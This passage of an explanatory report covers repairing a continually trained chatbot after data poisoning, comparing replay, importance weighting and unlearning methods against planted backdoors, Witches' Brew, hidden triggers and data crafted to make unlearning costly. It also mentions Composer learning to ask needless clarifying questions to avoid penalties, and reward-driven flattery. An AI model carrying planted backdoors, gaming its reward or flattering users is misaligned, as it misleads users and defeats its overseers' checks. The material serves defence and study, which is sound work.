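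If one in every thousand examples from days 13 to 30 repeats the claim in this way, there are 180 of these descendants. Removing all 300 original examples would leave all 180 in the replay. In some of the experiments described earlier, 100 examples were enough to maintain a planted behaviour, so the company could find every planted example and still end up with a corrupted chatbot. Dropping all the data from days 12 to 14 would still leave the 160 descendants that came later.

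FedRecover addresses a related problem, in which honest participants also responded to a poisoned model. But their data stayed clean, and only their updates needed correcting. In the chatbot's case, the false claim is in the text of the conversations, so correcting the gradients would not remove it.

The most obvious remedy is to search for descendants by content. A keyword search or an LLM judge can check the answers given to all users since day 12 for the false claim. Attribution may also find descendants, because they push the weights in much the same direction as the planted examples. Descendants are harder to find when the fault is vague, such as flattery, which may have slightly altered thousands of conversations.

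The company could also keep users' opening questions, discard the old chatbot's answers, have the chatbot being retrained write new ones, and score those with an automated reward signal. This would remove the corrupted answers, but also users' real reactions to them. Users' later messages would be mostly unusable because they respond to the discarded answers.

Reinforcement learning offers a less drastic option, known as importance weighting. During the replay, the company multiplies the weight of each logged answer y to a prompt x by:

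$$w = \frac{\pi_{replay}(y|x)}{\pi_{logged}(y|x)}$$

Each answer's weight is the probability that the replayed chatbot would give it, divided by the probability under the chatbot that actually gave it. If the corrupted chatbot had a 50% chance of making the false claim and the replayed one has a 0.5% chance, the weight is 0.01, and 180 descendants count for about two. The company needs to have recorded which version of the chatbot wrote each answer. The weight also becomes unreliable for long answers, because it multiplies small differences over every word. And it can't correct for users who now believe the claim and repeat it in their own messages.

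The company could prepare by always serving a small share of users from an older checkpoint and storing their conversations separately. If a newer version turned out to be corrupted, the company would then have some recent data from people who had never used that version.

These remedies are untested as repairs for a corrupted chatbot. The experiments on exact replay, SISA, S3T, Rewind-to-Delete and FedRecover all used datasets that did not change in response to the model. A realistic test would simulate users who react to a chatbot's answers, corrupt its training for three days, let it continue learning for 16 more, and then replay its training without the planted examples. Researchers could estimate how much damage the descendants had done by comparing the chatbot's harmful answers with those of a second copy trained with the same simulated users and no attack.

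## Can unlearning repair the current model without retraining?

Replay would make the company repeat 19 days of training, while approximate unlearning would adjust the day-30 weights directly. If unlearning worked with a small fraction of the computation, the company would have little reason to revert or replay. But the published results conflict. One method removed a planted backdoor when the developer knew only a tenth of the poisoned examples, while in other tests the same method and seven others failed even when given a complete list of them.

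### Four ways to change the weights

An influence function predicts how the weights would move if some examples were absent, so a developer can simply move them there. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) describes this step for linear models. If F is the set of examples to remove, the new weights are:

$$\theta_{new} = \theta + H^{-1} \sum_{z \in F} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Here H is the Hessian of the total loss, not the average loss. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the Hessian is 5 and the gradient on the 6 is −4, so the step moves the estimate from 2 to 1.2, while the correct answer is 1. Using the Hessian for the four remaining numbers would give exactly 1, but only because the squared loss is quadratic. A neural network's loss is not quadratic, and its Hessian is too large to invert exactly, so the step becomes less accurate the further the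 weights have to move.

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the suspect examples, changing the weights so that the loss on them rises. The loss has no upper limit, so nothing in the method tells the developer when to stop, and too many steps ruin the model. NegGrad+ reduces this risk by training on the retained examples R at the same time. It minimises:

$$\beta\, \bar L_R(\theta) - (1-\beta)\, \bar L_F(\theta)$$

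The bars mark averages over each set, and β is close to 1, so the retained data dominate. SCRUB compares the model's output with that of the original, corrupted model. It minimises:

$$\overline{\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) + L\right]}_R - \overline{\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)}_F$$

Here p₀ and p_θ are the probabilities that the original and the new model give to each possible output, and KL measures how much they differ. The new model therefore learns to match the original model's outputs on the retained examples and to differ from them on the suspect ones.

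The simplest approach is to continue training the model on everything except the suspect data and hope that it forgets that data. Some versions update only the last few layers, some reset those layers and train them again from scratch, and others add random noise to each training step.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) involves no further training. It estimates how important each weight is to a set of examples, typically from the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Let A_i be the importance of weight i to the training data as a whole, and B_i its importance to the suspects. SSD shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the suspects:

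$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min\left(\lambda \dfrac{A_i}{B_i},\, 1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } B_i > \alpha A_i \\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The developer chooses α, which sets how lopsided a weight's importance must be before SSD shrinks it, and λ, which sets how strongly to shrink it. With λ = 1, a weight that is 800 times as important to the suspects as to the rest shrinks to 1/800 of its value. SSD is fast for an image classifier trained for 100 passes over its data, because estimating the importances takes about one more pass. The company's chatbot was trained on each example only once, so a pass over all its data would take about as much computing as the original training, and the company would have to use a sample.

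### When the developer knows every poison

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods using a complete list of the poisoned examples with no false alarms, which the company would not have. The methods were gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB, SSD and four versions of continued training. They did not include the influence-function step.

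Each method could use up to 10% of the compute used in the original training. This was a generous limit for the image classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which had gone through its data 100 times and so could make ten more passes. For the company, 10% of the month's training would cover only 30,000 examples, once each. The team also tested a language model, GPT-2 with 355 million weights, fine-tuned for ten passes to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

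They used four kinds of poison:

- Witches' Brew, the clean-label attack on a single picture described earlier, here with 750 altered images.
- A backdoor in GPT-2. In the 355 training reviews that mentioned Disney, the team replaced the verdict with the word "Disney", so that the model would misjudge other reviews that mentioned it.
- An indiscriminate attack, with 750 to 1,250 altered images, which lowers the classifier's accuracy on everything.
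- Random noise, added to at least 1.5% of the images or reviews. It does no noticeable harm, but leaves a trace in the model that the team could measure.

No method removed Witches' Brew or the Disney backdoor while keeping the model accurate. Continued training preserved the image classifier's accuracy but did little or nothing against Witches' Brew. Gradient ascent weakened the attack but lowered accuracy by well over ten percentage points. Resetting and retraining GPT-2's last three layers reduced its accuracy to zero without removing the backdoor. The Witches' Brew results rest on few cases, because the attack had failed from the start on 71.2% of the 100 target pictures.

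Against the indiscriminate attack, some methods worked fairly well. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after ten passes of unlearning.

| Method | 750 poisons | 1,250 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Continued training, all layers | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Continued training, last three layers | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Last three layers retrained from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
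| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Full retraining without the poisons | 89.2% | 89.2% |

With 1,250 poisoned images, continuing to train the whole network recovered almost nine-tenths of the lost accuracy. SCRUB recovered about three-quarters in Pawelczyk and colleagues' figures, although they write that it completely failed against this attack. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ left the model no more accurate than random guessing among the ten classes. The attack is artificial, since the team put no limit on how strange the poisoned images could look, and making a set of them took about a week.

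The random noise served as a test for leftover traces. Suppose the team added noise ξ, with standard deviation s, to a training image, and let g be the gradient of the finished model's loss with respect to the pixels of the original image. The test statistic is:

$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{s\,\|g\|}$$

If the model has no trace of the noise, I follows a standard normal distribution; otherwise, its values shift away from zero. The cut-off is a value that fresh noise would pass 1% of the time. In the poisoned classifier, 2.8% of the noise patterns used in training passed it, and continued training did not change that figure. Adding noise to the training steps lowered it to 1.5%, with accuracy of 87.3% compared with 89.9% for full retraining. Gradient ascent lowered it to 1.8%, but accuracy was only 62.1%.

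Most of the methods had looked successful on the usual privacy test, which uses the loss on an example to infer whether the model trained on it. A good score on that test is therefore not proof of a repair. Failing the noise test matters less to a company repairing its model than to someone enforcing a privacy law, because a faint trace of harmless noise does not make a chatbot behave badly. The failures on Witches' Brew and the Disney backdoor are more relevant to the company because the harmful behaviour remained.

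### Why a complete list was not enough

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poisons shift the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the shift takes more steps than the budget allows. To test this, they trained a simple classifier on ResNet-18 features and compared removing 384 poisons with removing 384 random clean images. The poisons had moved the weights much further.

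Their other explanation is that the shift lies at right angles to the directions in which clean data push the weights. They checked this with a linear model trained on 10,000 artificial examples and 1,000 poisons. The gradients from clean examples had almost no component in the direction that would have undone the poisons' effect.

Under the formula for unrolled training, later examples shrink an earlier change to the weights only in directions where their loss has curvature, so more clean data would not undo a shift in directions where that loss is flat. Hillel and colleagues suspected something similar when clean examples failed to dilute the effect of their planted ratings.

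This explains the failure of continued training well, at least if large networks behave like the simple models in these two tests. It doesn't explain the failure of gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB, which all use the poisons themselves. Those methods may fail on Witches' Brew partly because its poisons have correct labels. If the developer raises the loss on a picture of a truck labelled "truck", the model gets worse at recognising trucks. A corrupt chatbot conversation could cause the same problem, because it may contain ten true sentences and one false claim, and gradient ascent would make all eleven less likely.

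### Where unlearning has worked

Simple patch backdoors are much easier to remove. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) added a small patch to 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, labelled those 5,000 as one class, and then gave each unlearning method the full list of poisoned images. All but five of the methods neutralised the backdoor and kept the classifier accurate. One of the five made the model put every image in the attacker's class, so its accuracy fell to 10% and the attack worked almost every time.

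SSD was the method that removed the BadNet backdoor for Goel and colleagues when they had identified only 50 of the 500 poisoned images. All 500 images have the same patch and probably rely on the same few weights, so 50 are enough to locate those weights. Shrinking these weights also removes the effect of the other 450 images.

The importance ratios support this explanation. After the patch attack, a few weights were about 800 times as important to the known poisons as to the rest of the data. With cat and dog labels swapped, no ratio reached 200, and SSD failed completely. Confusion between two classes seems to involve many weights that the model also depends on for other purposes, so no small group has an unusually high ratio.

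Goel and colleagues found that SSD also damaged the model, lowering accuracy on images without the patch by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) traced much of this damage to errors in the importance estimates. SSD divides one estimate by another, which measures a weight's importance to the training data as a whole. If that second estimate is wrongly close to zero, the ratio becomes very large and SSD shrinks a weight that the model needs.

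They based each weight's importance on how much it affects the length of the model's output vector. An earlier variant of SSD had used the squared length, which produces more extreme values. They also automated the choice of how strongly to shrink the weights. Their search measures how far accuracy on the known poisons falls, using the attacker's labels, and then adds a margin because unknown poisons remain.

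The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the images poisoned, and with lists that ranged from a single known poison to all of them. The paper's method lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41 percentage points, compared with 5.68 for SSD. It also "healed" 93.7% of the poison, meaning that the model gave images with the patch their correct label instead of another wrong one. SSD healed 83.4% and full retraining 40.7%. Retraining healed less because most of the lists were incomplete.

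These results do not contradict those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who used different attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried SSD with many settings against the random noise, and it failed even when the list included every poison. They attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial. The failure also fits the explanation based on shared weights, because each image received different noise, so the poisons had no common pattern for a few weights to represent.

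By this reasoning, SSD would work better on the company's 300 examples about a made-up animal than on a general drift towards flattery. The examples all teach one association that little else in the data involves, whereas flattery probably depends on many weights that also help the chatbot to be polite. But this is an extrapolation from small image classifiers, and a language model may store a false claim more diffusely than an image classifier stores a patch.

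### When most of the list is harmless

The tests so far used lists that contained only poisons, but attribution produces lists with many false alarms. Li and colleagues compared five repairs using the images that Δ-Influence had flagged, of which only 2% to 37% were poisoned, depending on the attack and dataset. Continued training removed the attacks about as well as full retraining, with a similarly small loss of accuracy and much less computing. On the larger photographs of Imagenette, it kept accuracy noticeably higher than full retraining did. SCRUB and SSD also removed the attacks, but they reduced accuracy by damaging what the model had learned from the harmless images on the list. A fifth method, which trains the model to give random outputs on the flagged images, did not reliably remove the attacks.

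SCRUB did much more damage to the models when the lists were less precise. With the Δ-Influence lists, it caused only minor losses in performance. When Li and colleagues gave it the lists from plain EK-FAC and two older detection methods, the resulting models performed no better than untrained ones, and the attacks stopped working on them only for that reason.

False alarms do less harm in continued training than in gradient ascent, because the model just doesn't see the flagged example again and keeps most of what it already learned from it. In an earlier estimate, the company flagged 12,800 examples to find its 300 corrupt ones. Gradient ascent on that list would train the chatbot away from about 12,500 good examples, while leaving the list out of a few days of further training would do very little damage.

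Continued training handles missed poisons badly. Goel and colleagues found that it did little against their patch backdoor until the developer had identified most of the poisoned images, since the rest were still in the training data. SSD, by contrast, can work from a few poisons but not from a list full of harmless examples. The company could therefore make two lists from the same attribution scores. Staff could check the top of the ranking by hand and use the 30 or so confirmed poisons for SSD, then leave the whole long list out of any later training. No one in these studies tried that combination.

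Continued training removed Witches' Brew for Li and colleagues but not for Pawelczyk and colleagues, although both teams trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues suggest that the attack was easier to undo than people had thought, because only a few of its poisons matter and influence functions find them. This can't fully explain the difference, because Pawelczyk and colleagues removed every poison. The two teams may have used different learning rates or trained for different lengths of time. Li and colleagues also removed thousands of clean images that the influence function had linked to the mistake, which may have helped. Until someone runs both versions side by side, the company should try continued training but test whether it worked.

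### Removed or only suppressed?

A repaired model can pass a test while retaining much of what it learned from the poisoned data. In the label-flipping experiments in *MUBox*, some unlearning methods restored the classifier's accuracy on new images from the affected classes, but the classifier still gave the attacker's labels to many of the poisoned images it had trained on.

Researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning a language model after unlearning can restore capabilities that had apparently been removed, sometimes with little new data. This suggests that some unlearning methods make the model less likely to express what it learned but leave most of the underlying knowledge in place. Relearning is a particular concern for a chatbot that trains on new user data every day.

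A test could miss the problem. As a rough example, suppose the chatbot's log-odds of making the false claim, where 0 is an even chance, were −9 on day 11 (about one answer in 8,000) and 4 by day 30 (98% of answers). Gradient ascent then lowers them to −6, or about one answer in 400. If the company samples 100 answers, it will probably see no false claims and conclude that the repair has worked. But the chatbot is now only 6 units from an even chance instead of 9, so it would take about a third less training on the claim to bring the behaviour back.

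The company's data may well supply that training, because the logs still contain any corrupt examples that attribution missed, as well as innocent users' conversations that repeat the claim. A full revert has the same problem if the company reuses the data, but the chatbot would at least start from −9.

The company can check for suppression by trying to teach the claim again. It would train copies of the day-11 checkpoint and the repaired chatbot on 5, 10, 20 and 40 of the confirmed corrupt examples, and record when each begins to repeat the claim. If the repaired chatbot needs far fewer examples than the checkpoint, much of the original learning is still there. The company should also train another copy of the repaired chatbot on several days of ordinary conversations and test it for the claim after each day's training. Both checks take much less computing than replaying 19 days.

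Suppression may still be good enough as a temporary measure. If the false claim is dangerous, a chatbot that almost never makes it is better than one that makes it constantly, and the company can prepare a replay in the meantime.

### Data designed to be slow to remove

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but an attacker can make the guarantee expensive to keep. Marchant and colleagues studied certified removal, which applies the influence-function step to linear models. The guarantee is that the updated model is statistically hard to distinguish from one retrained without the deleted data. The developer adds random noise during the original training to hide small errors in the step, and keeps a running upper bound, b, on the total error. Each removal shifts the weights by Δθ and raises the bound:

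$$b \leftarrow b + \gamma\, \|X\|\, \|\Delta\theta\|\, \|X\Delta\theta\|$$

X is the table of the remaining examples' features, and γ limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and ε and δ set how strict the guarantee is, the developer must retrain from scratch once b exceeds:

$$b_{max} = \frac{\sigma\epsilon}{\sqrt{2\log(3/2\delta)}}$$

*Hard to Forget* cites earlier work in which a single unlearning update was about a thousand times faster than retraining, and a developer could make as many as 10,000 updates before the error grew too large. Those figures assumed there was no attacker. The attacker in *Hard to Forget* contributes training data with small changes that a person is unlikely to notice, and later asks the organisation to delete it. The changes are chosen to raise the error bound as much as possible, so that deletion triggers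 full retraining.

The shift Δθ appears twice in the update, so an example that moves the weights twice as far uses up four times as much of the allowed error. The attacker can therefore look for examples whose removal would cause a large shift or, to save compute, just for examples with large gradients. The attacker can craft these examples using similar data from elsewhere instead of the organisation's own data. Marchant and colleagues designed the attack for a single deletion request, but found that it also worked when the organisation removed the crafted examples over several requests.

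A poisoner who wants to corrupt the company's chatbot would not have to request deletion, because the company would try to remove the examples itself. The slowdown would not have to be deliberate either. If poisons generally shift the weights further than clean examples do, as Pawelczyk and colleagues found in their simple classifier, removing them would tend to use up the allowed error quickly.

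The guarantee applies only to linear models with a bowl-shaped loss, so the company could not use it for the whole chatbot. SSD and continued training have no error bound that could trigger retraining, and the developer decides in advance how long they run. An attacker would instead have to make these methods less effective, for example by wording each planted example differently so that no small group of weights stands out. Goel and colleagues call for tests against attackers who know which unlearning method the developer will use, but did not run any.

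## When is targeted repair a better choice than a full revert?

A company that discovers a corrupted update has to decide immediately which model to serve, but it can decide later how to recover the useful learning. In the running example, the company can restore the day-11 chatbot on day 30 without knowing which examples caused the damage, much as OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. The company can then run attribution, replay and testing on copies for as long as necessary.

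The company can still attempt a repair after reverting, as long as it keeps the day-30 weights and the logs. The restored chatbot also collects new conversations that the corrupted one has not influenced. If a replay is ready on day 35, the company can append the data from days 31 to 35 to it.

A revert is a poor emergency measure if it brings back a more dangerous fault, such as giving wrong drug doses, that later updates had fixed. There may also be no earlier version worth serving. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks published by NIST, the US standards institute, describes how Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations in real time, and Microsoft took it offline.

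### What each choice is expected to cost

Let L be the value of the learning that a revert discards, not counting what new data would soon teach the model again. Attribution, replay and testing together cost C. With probability f, the repaired model fails its tests, and the company has spent C and still loses L. If the repaired model passes, the company loses only ℓ, the value of the good examples it removed along with the bad ones. Let p be the chance that the company releases a repaired model that is still harmful, and D the damage that model would do before anyone noticed. If the revert itself removes the harm, a repair is worth attempting when:

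$$(1-f)(L-\ell) > C + pD$$

The left side is the value of the learning that the company expects to save.

Suppose the learning from each example is worth $1, so L is $190,000. One replay costs $3,000 in computing, and the tests described below need nine replays. Attribution and the staff time to check its results add $10,000, so C is $37,000. A harmful release would do $1 million of damage. These amounts are invented to show which quantities matter. The table compares a false claim planted by five accounts with a general drift towards flattery.

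| | Planted claim | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the repair fails its tests (f) | 20% | 80% |
| Value of good examples removed (ℓ) | $1,000 | $47,500 |
| Chance of releasing a harmful model (p) | 2% | 5% |
| Learning the company expects to save | $151,200 | $28,500 |
| Cost of trying plus expected damage | $57,000 | $87,000 |

For the planted claim, the company removes all data from the five accounts and from a few innocent accounts that looked similar, along with later conversations that repeat the claim. The day-11 checkpoint had no information about the made-up animal, so the repair will probably work. It would be worth attempting even if the chance of releasing a harmful model were as high as 11%.

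For flattery, the table assumes that the company removes a quarter of the data since day 11. The 80% failure rate is a guess based on Rosser and Lee's experiments, in which filtering failed for six of seven broad habits. The repair isn't worth attempting even if a harmful release would do no damage, because the attempt costs $37,000 and the company expects to save only $28,500.

But the company doesn't have to give up the 19 days of learning in the flattery case. If it suspects that users' ratings had too much weight, it can return to day 11 and repeat the training on all the data with less weight on the ratings. This doesn't require scoring individual examples, but it will only fix the problem if the weight on the ratings was the cause.

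The result for the planted claim depends heavily on how much damage a harmful release would do. If the attacker had instead taught the chatbot to write insecure code, and a harmful release would do $20 million of damage, a 2% chance of such a release would cost $400,000 on average. That is more than the value of everything the chatbot learned in the 19 days, so the company should revert even though the cause is narrow.

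Early detection also favours the revert. If the company had noticed the planted claim after day 15, a full revert would have lost only $40,000 of learning, and the company could expect to save $31,200 of that through targeted repair. The nine replays would cost about $5,700 instead of $27,000, but attribution, checking and the expected damage would still bring the total cost of repair to $35,700.

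### Services that release several updates a day

Cursor updates Composer about every five hours, so a prompt revert would discard very little. For Tab, the company's autocomplete model, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, according to Jain (2025) in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Jain says that most other providers instead train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months.

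A longer revert would lose measurable improvements. The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests of Composer, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Neither post gives the number of updates behind these gains, so we can't calculate how much one day's learning improved either model.

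Replay is also harder for services of this kind. Tab's training uses a policy gradient, which estimates how to change the weights to increase the average reward J:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(a|s)\; R(s,a)\right]$$

Here, s is the user's code, a is the model's suggestion, π is the probability the model gives that suggestion, and R is the reward, which is higher if the user accepts the suggestion. The formula holds only when the suggestions come from the model being updated. During a replay, the logged suggestions come from the model versions that were in service at the time. If the company removes only a few examples, the replayed model may stay close to those versions for a while, but the difference can grow with each update.

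Importance weighting can correct for part of this gap, but Jackson and colleagues warn that training on another version's data makes learning harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor handles hundreds of millions of requests a day, so it could probably do better by reverting a few updates and collecting new data.

The faults that Cursor describes did not come from a small set of bad examples either. Besides sending malformed commands, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it did not write. When monitoring showed that it was making fewer edits, staff changed the reward function. Deleting the conversations with the most unnecessary questions would have left the incentive in place.

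Neither Cursor post mentions data attribution or a rollback. OpenAI blames reward signals, not particular training examples, for the flattery and goblin problems, and its accounts don't describe a rollback guided by attribution either.

### Testing a repaired model

A repaired model that no longer repeats the false claim may have changed for some other reason. To check, the company can train three versions from the day-11 checkpoint:

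- one with all the data
- one without the suspect examples
- one without an equal number of randomly chosen examples

The random examples should come from the same days as the suspects and, where possible, cover similar subjects. If the harm also disappears when the company removes the random examples, the test hasn't shown that the suspects were responsible.

The company should train each version several times with different random seeds. Suppose all three runs with the full data produce the false claim, and all three runs without the suspects do not. If the suspects made no difference, the three harmless runs could have been any three of the six. The chance that they would be exactly the three without the suspects is:

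$$\frac{1}{\binom{6}{3}} = \frac{1}{20} = 5\%$$

With two runs of each kind, the chance would be one in six, which is too high to be convincing. With four, it would be one in 70. The nine replays in the cost estimate are three runs of each of the three versions.

The company also needs to set aside some harmful prompts before it scores anything, and not use them for attribution. Removing the examples most closely linked to one set of prompts may fix the answers to those prompts but leave the false claim in other conversations. The new tests should include reworded questions, other languages and longer conversations. They should also use both multiple-choice and open questions, since the planted claims in Hillel and colleagues' experiments appeared much more often in multiple-choice answers.

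The number of answers matters too. If a fraction r of answers contain the false claim, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when:

$$n \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

If the company samples 3,000 answers and finds no false claims, it can be about 95% confident that the rate of false claims is below one in 1,000. But if the chatbot answers a million questions of this kind a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 1,000 false claims a day.

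Finally, the company should check how much useful learning survived. If S is the model's score on some test of ability, the share of the gain that the repair kept is:

$$\frac{S_{repaired} - S_{day\ 11}}{S_{day\ 30} - S_{day\ 11}}$$

A repair needs several different tests because it can preserve one ability and damage another. By the same formula, Xiao and Aranguri's filtering kept all of preference training's improvement in school mathematics, but only about two-thirds of its improvement in answering safe requests.

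NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) notes that it can be difficult or impossible to predict how a change will affect a model without making the change and testing the result. If the repaired chatbot passes these tests, the company can release it to a small share of users first and keep the day-11 version ready.

### Why a hidden trigger can pass every test

These tests check for harm that the company already knows about. The attacker may also have planted a behaviour that appears only after a certain phrase, which testers might never type. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about four years.

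Some methods try to reconstruct a trigger from the model instead of testing every possible one. Vassilev and colleagues note that these methods generally assume the trigger is a fixed pattern, and that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers. They also cite a result that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data without assumptions about the attack. For example, a chatbot may learn from ordinary conversations that a rare product code calls for an unusual answer. A planted trigger teaches the same kind of association, which may not differ statistically from a legitimate one.

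This is a reason to remove more than the examples linked to the known harm. If the five accounts also planted a trigger in their other conversations, dropping everything from those accounts would remove it, but dropping only the 300 examples found so far would not. A full revert protects against unknown attacks better than any targeted repair because it removes anything that any account planted after day 11, though it doesn't remove a trigger planted earlier. The estimate of p should include the risk from unknown attacks, which could be the largest part of p if the attacker was skilled.

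### Records to keep from the start

The company can't do most of this work unless it began keeping records before the attack.

| Record | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|
| An identifier for each example and the account it came from | Remove everything from a suspicious account |
| The order and grouping of examples, with the random seeds | Repeat the training and compute scores for that run |
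| Checkpoints with the optimizer's state | Restart from just before the attack |
| The model version that wrote each answer | Find conversations with a corrupted chatbot, and calculate importance weights |
| Reward rules, filters and discarded examples | Trace faults in how the company handled the data |
| Test results for each checkpoint | Estimate when the harm began |

Discarded examples are worth keeping because they can contain the evidence, as they did when Cursor left malformed commands out of training. In its draft, NIST also asks organisations to record changes software makes to in-memory data during training, which might include truncating long conversations.

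Storing every checkpoint is manageable even at Cursor's pace. A release every five hours for 19 days would produce about 91 checkpoints. For a model with 7 billion weights, each checkpoint would take 84 gigabytes if it stored every weight and Adam's two running averages for that weight at four bytes per number. All 91 would take less than 8 terabytes.

### What official guidance covers

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed. It says organisations need to verify and validate a system each time new data or user feedback enters the model. It also says they should abort a training run and audit the database if the database fails its certificate check before the run.

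These measures can reveal that someone altered the data after the company stored it, but they do much less against dishonest users. If an attacker gives a thumbs-up to a false answer and the company records it accurately, the record will pass every integrity check. The company can still use the record later to find out which account the rating came from.

Other parts of the guidance suit this kind of attack less well. The NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data so that the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, if there are few of them. Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data made little difference to whether their backdoors worked. The guidance also treats abrupt changes in performance as a sign of an attack and gradual ones as a sign of drift, or natural change in the data over time. A false claim about one animal might not change overall performance enough to register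 as either.

Vassilev and colleagues come closer to recommending attribution. They describe poison forensics, Shan and colleagues' method for tracing a detected attack to its source, as an additional layer of defence. They also recommend access controls and records of where data came from.

AI News reports that a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires recovery plans for attacks on AI so that an organisation can restore a "known good state". Restoring a saved version under such a plan would get the day-11 chatbot back into service, but recovering the 19 days of learning is a separate task.

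### When the records have to be deleted

Limits on how long a company may keep user data can make a repair impossible. If the company deletes conversations after 14 days, then on day 30 it has only the data from days 17 to 30. The 300 corrupt examples no longer exist, so attribution can't score them, and the company may never learn which accounts sent them.

In this case, the deletion also makes the repair simpler. The company can restart from day 11 and train on the remaining 140,000 examples, which include none of the original 300 corrupt ones. It permanently loses the good data from days 12 to 16, and it still has to find later conversations that repeat the false claim. If the attack had happened on days 20 to 22, the corrupt examples would still be in the data and the company would need to find them.

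Many privacy laws also let people ask a company to delete their data. If someone does so on day 20, the company can't include that person's conversations in a replay, so it can't reproduce the original run exactly. If the company used unlearning on day 20 to remove the influence of conversations from day 5, reverting to the day-11 checkpoint restores that influence, which the company then has to remove again. An attacker could also request deletion to destroy the evidence.

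The NSA guidance has some of the same tension. It recommends an append-only database where feasible, but acknowledges that organisations may need to delete older material and advises them to anonymise sensitive data. The planted claim was relatively easy to repair because the company could drop all of the attacker's data at once. It would lose that option if it removed every link between conversations and accounts.

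A partial solution is to store the conversations separately from the permanent record. That record would contain only a random code for each account and example, the position in the training order and the model version. The company could then delete a conversation without breaking the record, and still see which updates had used it. It would have to check whether the law treats those codes, and any compressed gradients it keeps for later attribution, as personal data.
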